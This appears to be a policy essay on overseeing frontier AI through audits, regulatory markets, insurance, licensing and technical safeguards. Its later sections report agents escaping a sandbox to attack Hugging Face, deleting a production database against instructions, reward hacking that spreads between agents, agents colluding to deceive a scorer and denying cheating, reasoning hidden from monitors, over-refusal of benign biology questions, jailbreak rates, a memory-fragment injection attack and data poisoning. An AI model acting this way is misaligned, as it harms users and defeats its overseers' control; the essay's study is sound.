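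In November METR published a deeper assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Doubling the pace of progress is one way to cross the company's threshold for automated research. Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

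This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. The shallower October review had been published in full. An auditor who sees more confidential evidence will have more to leave out, so the public must take more of the conclusion on trust.

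### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
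| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The arrangements vary in length and access. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look at training, testing and internal use, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", though it hopes for a fuller assessment in 2027.

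Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's work looks much like a contractor's, and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which counts in its favour, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to audit a company that might buy it.

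OpenAI can ask assessors to remove confidential information and to delay publication. It may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because the finding is unfavourable, and both Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when a restriction affected their conclusions. These rights are valuable because an auditor who can report that OpenAI refused a request for records puts some pressure on the company, even without seeing the records.

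The rule about employees is more troubling. If an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor during a training run, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo proves it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal but not what the engineer said.

The limit on what Transluce can publish about internal models could matter even more, since one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. If Transluce found a similar danger in an unreleased model, it could not tell the public. It would give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but is still part of the organisation under review.

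Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that Nightingale researchers have since warned that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding.

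Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise, which seems right. All four also concentrate on how models behave in training, testing and internal use, which leaves a large gap. None is an application audit of ChatGPT as a lonely fifteen-year-old uses it, although ChatGPT is the product at issue in most of the lawsuits against OpenAI.

### The White House Accord

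OpenAI presents its pilots as fulfilling a commitment to the US government. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies pledged, among other things, to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord's title is misleading because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

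*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the White House announced two deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The order is odd, since companies will choose their auditors a month before they know the standards, which may encourage them to hire whoever is available.

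The Accord is voluntary, so it imposes no fines for missed deadlines and gives auditors no legal right to enter a building or read a file. The government can still apply pressure through contracts and publicity, and a company that lied to customers about its audits might face a consumer-protection lawsuit.

### Making audits compulsory

The Illinois law and the draft House bill of June 2026 both specify how often outside audits must take place. Frequency is easy to write into a statute, but it is a poor measure of an audit's quality. Two audits a year of a company's paperwork could reveal less than one team with access to its training records.

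*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. A legislature could use such a scale to require deeper checks for companies with more dangerous models. The scale would also help readers tell how thorough an audit was, since the word can currently refer to either a review of one document or months of work inside a company.

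Laws that require audits can be easy to avoid. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission yearly bias audits and publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found only 18 published audits. The law gives employers so much discretion over whether it covers their software that the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it. A frontier AI law based on revenue and training compute would be harder to avoid because it would cover only a few well-known companies.

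Gyges objects in part that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A statute could address this by guaranteeing access and letting a public body approve or assign auditors. Social ties would be harder to deal with while the field is so small. METR is already assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, and if many more companies need auditors at once, they will compete for the same few experts or settle for firms that know how to check documents but not models.

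Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that auditors lack a definite standard for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Companies do not make standardised claims about this risk, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. A model may do well on alignment tests because training taught it to pass them. An official certificate could therefore reassure people without reducing the risk. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can debate it and develop standards.

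Companies pay their own financial auditors, and this doesn't make the audits worthless. But those auditors work under detailed legal rules on independence, and a second firm can check the same accounts against the same standards. Nobody can yet check a claim that an AI model has no hidden aims in this way.

The objection is weaker for governance audits. An outsider needs no new science to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, monitored the training runs it said it would, and reported what it found. Legislators could reasonably require such audits now, and require auditors to label their views on misalignment as judgements and include as much of the evidence as security allows. Anthropic's redactions suggest that companies will define security broadly if the choice is theirs, so legislators would also need to specify who settles disputes about what the public may read.

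## Licensed private regulators, insurance and professional licensing

An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a financial reason to please it. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, addresses such problems by choosing rules under which people who act in their own interests still produce the result the rule-maker wants. For example, if a parent has one child cut a cake and lets the other choose the first slice, the first child will cut evenly, even if neither cares about fairness. Regulatory markets, insurance and professional licensing are meant to do the same for AI by giving private regulators, companies and engineers, respectively, a financial reason to favor safety.

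### How a regulatory market would work

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). A government would decide how safe AI must be, and private regulators would compete to bring companies to that level of safety at the lowest cost.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a system in which the government first sets an outcome, for example that a model makes it no easier to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do. The government then licenses several private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits, whose methods can achieve that outcome. Each AI company must hire one of them or face penalties. The private regulator sets the technical requirements, such as which biology tests a model must undergo, and checks whether the company meets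 them. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the government can also authorise the regulator to collect fines. The government keeps checking whether the regulator's methods achieve the outcome, and can suspend or revoke its licence if they don't.

Hadfield wants this arrangement because governments lack the knowledge to write technical rules for AI and therefore leave the details to industry. Companies and industry-led standards bodies then decide how much risk the public should bear. In a regulatory market, the government would make that decision, and private regulators could raise money from investors to develop better tests.

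American securities brokers already answer to a private regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which can fine them or expel them from the market. A government agency must approve FINRA's rules. FINRA has no competitors, so closing it would leave brokers without a regulator. Hadfield wants several licensed regulators so that officials can credibly threaten to close one.

### The most lenient regulator

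Competition also lets companies choose a lenient regulator. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict private regulator requires each customer to spend $10 million a year on safety, while a lenient one requires only $4 million. If both charge the same fee, a company saves $6 million a year by choosing the lenient one. Suppose the extra customers add $4 million to the lenient regulator's yearly profit, and its licence is worth $50 million. It then profits from leniency unless the government has at least an 8 per cent chance each year of catching it and revoking the licence.

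Clark and Hadfield answer that private regulators should compete on cost and convenience rather than safety, because each must achieve the outcome the government sets to keep its licence. Hadfield would add rules against conflicts of interest, and expects private regulators to watch for rivals that mislead the government. She also wants companies to be able to take their data when they switch regulators. That would help competition, but also make it easier to leave a strict regulator for a lenient one.

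*Both eyes open* (2023), which mathematically models a market in private regulation, warns the government against paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Companies would adjust their conduct to how closely the regulators were watching, which would discourage the regulators from investing in better methods. The paper recommends paying them unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

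These remedies work only if officials can recognise a failure. They can count driverless car crashes, but years may pass without a biological attack even if a private regulator's tests are worthless. The chance of catching a lenient regulator could then fall far below 8 per cent. Officials could repeat the tests, but they would need much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to supply. Hadfield argues that judging results takes less technical skill than writing the rules, or at least a different kind. That is plausible for common harms such as biased hiring, but much less plausible for catastrophes.

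The market for regulating frontier models would also be small. A private regulator with three customers might lose a third of its income if one left, so it would have a strong reason to keep that customer happy. Hadfield accepts that companies may sometimes capture their private regulators, but thinks this is probably no more likely than with public ones, since politicians need campaign money and officials may hope for jobs in the industry.

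### Registering models and agents

A government has to know which models exist before it can set sensible outcomes for them. In July 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of frontier models. To deploy such a model in the country, a developer would have to tell the government how much computing power and data it had used, where the data came from, how many parameters the model had, which tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The model would not have to pass any test. This information would stay confidential, unlike the frameworks that SB 53 makes companies publish.

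Business customers would enforce the scheme. Just as an employer must check that a new worker has permission to work, a company buying access to a model would face a penalty if it failed to check the model's registration. Developers at home and abroad would therefore have to register to sell. If officials found a serious danger, they could suspend the registration, and law-abiding customers would have to stop using the model. Customers' software might have to check the registration each time it called the model.

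A registry limited to deployed models would have missed the unreleased one involved in the July attack on Hugging Face. Suspension, like a shutdown order, would not stop criminals from using copies they had already downloaded. Still, the proposal would require little of developers, and it could help officials learn about dangers that several companies had noticed separately.

Hadfield proposes a separate registry for AI agents, which can sign contracts, buy goods and hire people with little supervision. If an agent orders $50,000 of stock and nobody pays, the supplier may not know whom to sue. Corporations once posed a similar problem, and the law now requires them to register an address where people can serve legal papers. An agent's registration could likewise name a person or company responsible for it. Hadfield thinks the law might eventually let agents own property and be sued directly,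 in which case they would need assets or insurance to pay claims. Registration would work best in ordinary commerce, where a supplier can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent. It would help less when an agent breaks into a server, because the owner has no chance to refuse.

### Verification in return for legal protection

American states have taken up a softer version of regulatory markets. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes it, calls the private checkers independent verification organisations. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), a company could choose to have one certify that it met a heightened standard of care, for example on children's safety. In return, the company would get some protection from lawsuits, which lawyers call a safe harbour.

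The difficulty is deciding how much legal protection to offer developers of certified models. Under an early version of California's SB 813, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could overcome that presumption, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A family suing over a teenager's death might then have lost because of a certificate based on poor tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

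Legislators dropped the presumption from the final version of SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Under the law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). No company has to hire a verifier, and the state has until January 2028 to develop the criteria for designating verifiers. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, as Fox-Sowell (2026) reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. The final version of SB 813 is fairer to victims but gives companies little reason to take part, because they could probably have shown a court a favourable audit anyway.

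California lets verifiers charge market rates but forbids any fee that depends on their findings. This removes the most direct incentive to give a favourable finding, although a verifier will still want the company to hire it again. Funding is already a problem for outside investigators. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of AI processing METR used in its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic has suggested government funding or a common pool, according to *SB 813* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). A pool would be better, because an evaluator could then criticise a developer without losing its income.

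Under HB 5222, a Connecticut law, the state will run a pilot with up to five verifiers from October 2027 until March 2031. A company can use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over injury or property damage of a kind that the verifier checked for. It can't use the evidence against the attorney general, and it loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). These conditions are good mechanism design because a company that hides a problem from its verifier may lose the protection it paid for.

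Under Connecticut's law, according to the legislature's analysis, each verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk when it applies, and the consumer protection commissioner decides whether to approve the application. This weakens the part of Hadfield's model meant to keep private firms from deciding how much danger the public should accept. Fathom, however, describes the state as setting the safety goals, and quotes Hadfield praising the law.

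Virginia has only ordered a study, with a report due on 1 November 2026 (Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026)). The draft House bill of June 2026 comes closest to the original idea. It would require large frontier developers to hire federally licensed verifiers, and a federal centre could revoke a verifier's licence. But the verifiers would mainly check compliance with the bill and the adequacy of companies' own plans, rather than whether models achieved a safety outcome the government had set.

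### How a premium can pay for a safeguard

Insurance can reward a safeguard without any official deciding that it is necessary. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a companion-chatbot company has a 2 per cent chance each year of having to pay $50 million in damages. Its expected loss is $1 million a year, and an insurer that adds 20 per cent for costs and profit charges it $1.2 million. A system that detects users in crisis would halve the risk and cost $400,000 a year. If the insurer halves the premium to $600,000, the company saves $200,000 a year after paying for the system.

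Without insurance, a company too small to pay $50 million might skip the safeguard, because it can lose only what it has. Compulsory insurance would make it pay for the full risk through its premium, but the insurer must be able to tell whether the safeguard works. If the insurer charges every chatbot company the same, a careful company gets no discount for its safeguard. Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for accidents, so insurers usually require the customer to pay part of each loss.

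### Where insurance breaks down

AI insurers have little claims data to set prices from, whereas car insurers have data on millions of past accidents. If an insurer covered 100 similar chatbot companies for a year and received no claims, each company's true yearly risk of a claim could still plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 3 per cent. For a $50 million claim, the expected yearly loss per company could then be anywhere from nothing to about $1.5 million. The companies would probably be using different models by the time the insurer had better data.

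Many customers may also claim at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $10 million loss, and collects $120 million a year in premiums. If the companies' accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing $100 million. But if the companies all use the same model, one flaw could hit every company in the same year and cost $10 billion. The average yearly loss would be the same, but the insurer would need more than 80 years of premiums to pay for that year.

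A pandemic could cost more than any insurer owns. Insurers therefore cap what they will pay, which weakens their incentive to reward prevention of the largest disasters. If a policy covers at most $50 million, the insurer has no financial reason to offer a larger discount for preventing a $10 billion disaster than a $50 million one. Nuclear power poses a similar problem. Since 1957, American law has combined private insurance for reactor operators with a limit on their liability and a promise of public help for larger losses. Such a scheme for AI could compensate more victims, but limiting what companies owe would also reduce their reason to prevent the worst accidents.

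### What insurers have done

Until recently, many business policies did not mention AI, so customers could hope that ordinary liability insurance covered an AI system's mistakes. The industry calls this "silent AI". In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. By November such exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). The market is still divided, and many policies still do not mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

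Broad exclusions are hard to apply because so much ordinary work involves AI. If a company's advertisement libels a competitor and a chatbot wrote the first draft, the company's insurer could argue that the claim arose out of AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over coverage. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

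A few insurers sell policies written for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, through insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance, which is close to the arrangement in the chatbot example. But most companies have not bought AI-specific policies, according to Erin Kenneally, whom Hinton (2026) interviewed for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*. Kenneally says that insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it, and that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents. Her company sells risk evidence to insurers, so she has an interest in making these claims. If the 92 per cent figure is even roughly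 right, insurers cannot simply reuse the discounts they offer for good cybersecurity.

A lower premium rewards a company for installing safeguards, but an exclusion usually applies whether or not the company has them. An exclusion leaves the risk with the company, which may encourage a rich company to be careful, but a small one may be unable to pay its victims.

### Licensing engineers

Sharma (2025), in *AI’s Hippocratic Oath*, would apply the incentive to individual engineers. Only licensed engineers could build commercial AI products. They would need standardised training and proof of competence, and would have to follow technical and ethical rules written by their profession. An engineer who fell below the minimum standard of care could lose the right to work.

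Sharma's main example is the rush to build medical AI during the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds of tools within months, some in four weeks. Reviewers found basic errors in the tools' training and testing. None was ready for use on patients, but hospitals were already using some. Under Sharma's proposal, selling such a tool would be malpractice.

Professional licensing could protect engineers who refuse a manager's unsafe request. At present, an engineer who refuses may lose the job to someone more willing. If every possible replacement would also risk losing a licence, the manager would have much less to gain by firing the first engineer. An appeal to engineers' conscience could not protect them in this way. Licensing would also apply to decisions made long before a product goes on sale.

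The main weakness of professional licensing is that a profession can enforce only the standards it has. The reviewers of the COVID tools could identify basic errors because researchers already knew how to test a diagnostic tool. Neither the engineers who build frontier models nor the auditors who check the models have a comparable standard. A licensing board would have to guess which methods to require, and could punish engineers for trying better ones. The case for licensing is therefore stronger for medical software than for frontier models.

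Responsibility would also be hard to assign. Hundreds of people may work on one model, and executives rather than engineers usually decide when to release it. AI agents do much of the work at companies such as OpenAI. A licensed engineer could sign off on the agents' work, as a civil engineer signs the drawings for a bridge, but the signature would mean little if the engineer had no time to check the work.

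## Safety in the design of models, systems and products

Audits, insurance and licences can give companies and engineers reasons to build safer products, but someone still has to know how to build them. Engineers can work on the data a model learns from, its training, the filters around it, its access to other systems, the monitoring of its users and the way the company releases it. A person who wants help making a pathogen may have to get past a safeguard at each of these points.

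### Training data

Developers can remove hazardous documents from the data before training starts. A model that has learned little virology can reveal little of it, even if a user persuades it not to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on fill-in-the-blank questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and their general knowledge barely declined. Filtering did about as well overall as circuit-breaking, which disrupts harmful processing inside the model, and on average it resisted one kind of automated attack better.

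Filtering training data is harder for frontier developers because they train on far more text. Bengio and colleagues note that filtering is expensive, makes mistakes and must work across many languages. Whether a document is harmful also depends on who reads it, since a paper on how a virus spreads may be as useful to a vaccine researcher as to an attacker. Filtering seems to work better for removing a whole field of knowledge than for preventing a narrow behaviour such as producing offensive text. A model with web search can also find papers that its developer left out of the training data.

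Attackers can also add malicious documents to a model's training data. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which as few as 250 such documents made a model misbehave when it received particular prompts.

Frontier models evidently retain a great deal of biological knowledge. SecureBio (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* that an early version of OpenAI's newest flagship model scored about 61 per cent on a hard virology test, against 21.6 per cent for experts. The later safeguards for such a model have to stop users from accessing this knowledge.

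### Training a model to refuse

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the most common method of teaching a model to behave well. People rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they devise attacks and train the model to refuse them.

Because the model learns from examples, it can fail on requests unlike any it has seen. For example, attackers have written harmful requests in Morse code or Swahili. Many leading models now resist most such tricks, but people keep finding new ones, and one crowdsourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. Training can also have odd side effects. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

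A model can stop refusing dangerous requests from one version to the next. SecureBio asked versions of GPT-6.2 Astra to help get a dangerous genetic sequence past the screening that DNA suppliers use. With OpenAI's biological filters switched off, earlier models had refused every time, but the new one refused only 2.1 per cent of requests. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still helped with the evasion, which could teach a user the method. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings to OpenAI on 30 October. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request, and released the model on 17 November.

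The versions with all of OpenAI's safeguards on refused every request, so they would probably have blocked an ordinary user too. But someone who tested only the finished product would have missed the problem. SecureBio found it because OpenAI let outsiders test the model with its filters off, which is a good argument for giving auditors that kind of access.

### Filters on inputs and outputs

A filter, or classifier, is a program separate from the main model that reads what the user types or what the model writes, and blocks anything that looks dangerous. Someone asking about pathogens must then fool both the filter and the model. Researchers have built attacks that do this by breaking several safeguards one after another. Filters also need extra computing power. Companies may switch them off for customers they trust, such as verified biologists, in which case the model's own refusals matter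 more.

A filter strict enough to stop nearly every dangerous question will also stop many harmless ones. SecureBio measures both kinds of error with BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts that experts sorted by risk. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) reports that on 29 October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3 per cent of the benign and borderline questions. A week later the model answered 56.7 per cent of them and still refused about 99 per cent of the hazardous ones. Anthropic had said it was reducing false alarms, and it seems to have done so here with almost no loss of safety, so the earlier setting was blocking students and researchers for very little benefit.

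Over roughly the same month, xAI's Grok 4.7 changed in the opposite direction. Its refusals of hazardous questions fell from 88.5 to about 80 per cent, although it already answered nearly all the harmless ones and so had little room to improve there. SecureBio traced both changes to the companies' filters. An audit done on release day could therefore be out of date within weeks, even if the model itself has not changed.

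### How often attackers get through

In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that skilled attackers given ten tries could still get past a leading model's safeguards about half the time. The figure came from developers' own tests of models released up to July 2025. The tests used prompt injection, meaning inputs specially written to defeat a model's safeguards. If each try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7 per cent.

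Newer figures vary widely by company. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost to break four models' safeguards reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in the July tests, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300. Attackers can choose the weakest model, which limits how much the two strong results protect the public. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use, so meeting it should be technically feasible for the others.

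Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up launched in December 2026, gives the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. That chance was 2.9 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The attacks differ from those behind the 2025 figure, so the change since then should not be read as a trend. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be about 25 per cent against Astra and 47 per cent against Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from failures, which raises the odds, and a company may close the account after the third try, which lowers them.

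An attacker who gets past the safeguards may still fail to get a weapon, because the answer may be wrong or too vague to use. The figures measure how well the safeguards work, but give little indication of how many attackers would succeed in a laboratory.

### Asking a model and limiting it

Agents raise a different problem because they take actions. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. *From Alignment to Access Control* uses the term "Pretty Please" enforcement for safeguards like this, which rely on the model to follow a rule written in plain English. The rule may well make good behaviour more likely, but the model can misread it, ignore it in pursuit of its task or follow an attacker's instructions instead.

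An enforced limit works outside the model. When the agent tries to run a command, a checkpoint intercepts it and sends it to a separate program, which checks it against the rules. The checkpoint then runs or blocks the command based on the result. If the agent's account has no permission to delete the database, the deletion is blocked however the agent interpreted its instructions. This is ordinary computer security, which companies have applied to human employees for decades.

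A second language model used to check an agent can miss forbidden instructions. An attack called FragFuse splits a forbidden instruction into fragments and hides them among harmless text in the agent's memory. It defeated three tools that use language models to police agents.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much warning a model against cheating reduces it. The security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises each, in three versions: with no warning, with an instruction to solve the exercise legitimately, and with a list of banned behaviour and a threat of automatic failure. Researchers checked each of the 1,518 attempts. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 per cent without a warning to 8.5 per cent with the strictest one, a large improvement for a few lines of text. But eight models still cheated, and in four the warning increased cheating. Some of the cheating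 also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own computers, which is arguably worse.

Enforced limits fail too, though usually because of an engineering mistake or a hidden flaw. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped from a sandbox through a previously unknown flaw. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave agents internet access during a hacking test because a real attacker would have it, and a few of them used it to act against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. If a specialist institute can get this wrong, a small company that connects an agent to its email probably can too.

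Tighter limits reduce what an agent can do; for example, it cannot book a meeting if it is not allowed to send email. Companies often compromise by having a person approve risky actions, but people tend to trust the agent too much, and they cannot keep up with one that acts every second.

If someone asks an agent about pathogens, an enforced limit can prevent it from ordering laboratory supplies or running specialised biology software unless the customer has proved who they are. The limit can't prevent the model from writing dangerous information in a chat, because that requires judging what the text means, and the judgement can be wrong. Permission settings can't prevent flattery either, for the same reason.

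### Agents that cheat

Reward hacking is when an agent satisfies the automatic check on its work without doing the work properly. Gray Swan tests for it with 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

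| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too big to be chance, but small differences mean much less. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so it may be hardly better than Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

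A company should not rely on one ranking to choose a model. Google's newest models were among the strongest on a test of hidden instructions in the material an agent reads. Attackers who had 15 tries succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time.

Low rates on ordinary tasks may also not carry over to harder ones. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models the AI Security Institute tested in July cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. GPT-6.2 Astra came out four months later and may be better, but the two tests are too different to show that it is.

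Reward hacking can also spread between agents that work together, which is more worrying. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When told that work would count if it passed the visible tests, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, without any example to follow. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated, including models that rarely did so alone. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

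Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated as well. When agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. A model that cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs when working alone could therefore cheat much more often in a team, and companies increasingly use agents in teams. According to Faisal, before the July attack about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. One fairly easy precaution would be to delete rejected work from the shared record instead of only labelling it.

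### Monitoring after release

The person asking about pathogens might split the project into thirty harmless-looking questions and ask them over a month. A filter that checks each message separately may pass them all, but a monitor that analyzes the whole account is more likely to detect the pattern. Staff can then close the account or call the police.

An attacker can respond to monitoring by opening several accounts or using several companies' models. Monitoring will also flag some vaccine researchers, and a company that reads a month of everyone's conversations learns a great deal about its users. It is probably easier to justify for a few extreme dangers than for general misbehaviour.

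With agents, companies monitor the model as well as the user. A monitor can check the agent's actions and, in many models, read the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Reading this reasoning has been one of the most useful safeguards, but it is easy to undermine. If developers penalise a model in training for suspicious reasoning, it may learn to hide the reasoning and continue the behaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, AI Security Institute, 2026) found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the institute had expected. It is also unclear how much existing monitors miss, since many of the techniques are new and, according to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood".

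### Choosing how to release a model

All of these safeguards depend on a decision the company makes at the end: who gets the model, and in what form.

| Form of release | What users can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Only staff can use it | Watch or stop any run |
| App or online service | Send requests | Filter, monitor, close accounts, repair or withdraw the model |
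| Service that allows retraining | Change how a hosted copy behaves | The same, and inspect the customer's training data |
| Open weights | Copy, run and alter the model on their own machines | Publish a better version, which people may ignore |

A company can also widen access in stages, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced hacking functions, so that problems appear while few people have access. This works if the company is willing to wait for the results and the early users resemble the later ones. Selected testers are unlikely to include someone seeking help with a dangerous pathogen, so a staged release may not reveal that kind of misuse.

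Open weights are different because nobody can recall them after release. Sites such as Hugging Face can remove a dangerous model, which will deter casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can pass it on. When a model runs on a home computer, the developer can't filter its output, monitor its use or close the user's account. The model will still refuse some requests, but users can soon remove those refusals. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which retraining on fewer than 100 examples undid the techniques developers use to make a model "unlearn" something. Removing dangerous material from the original training data holds up better, and may be the most important safeguard for open models. Modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

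There are still good reasons to publish weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so researchers in poorer countries can often only build on what others release. They can adapt an open model to a language that large companies neglect. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records elsewhere, and outsiders can look for flaws the developer missed. For a model too weak to be dangerous, these benefits easily outweigh the risk.

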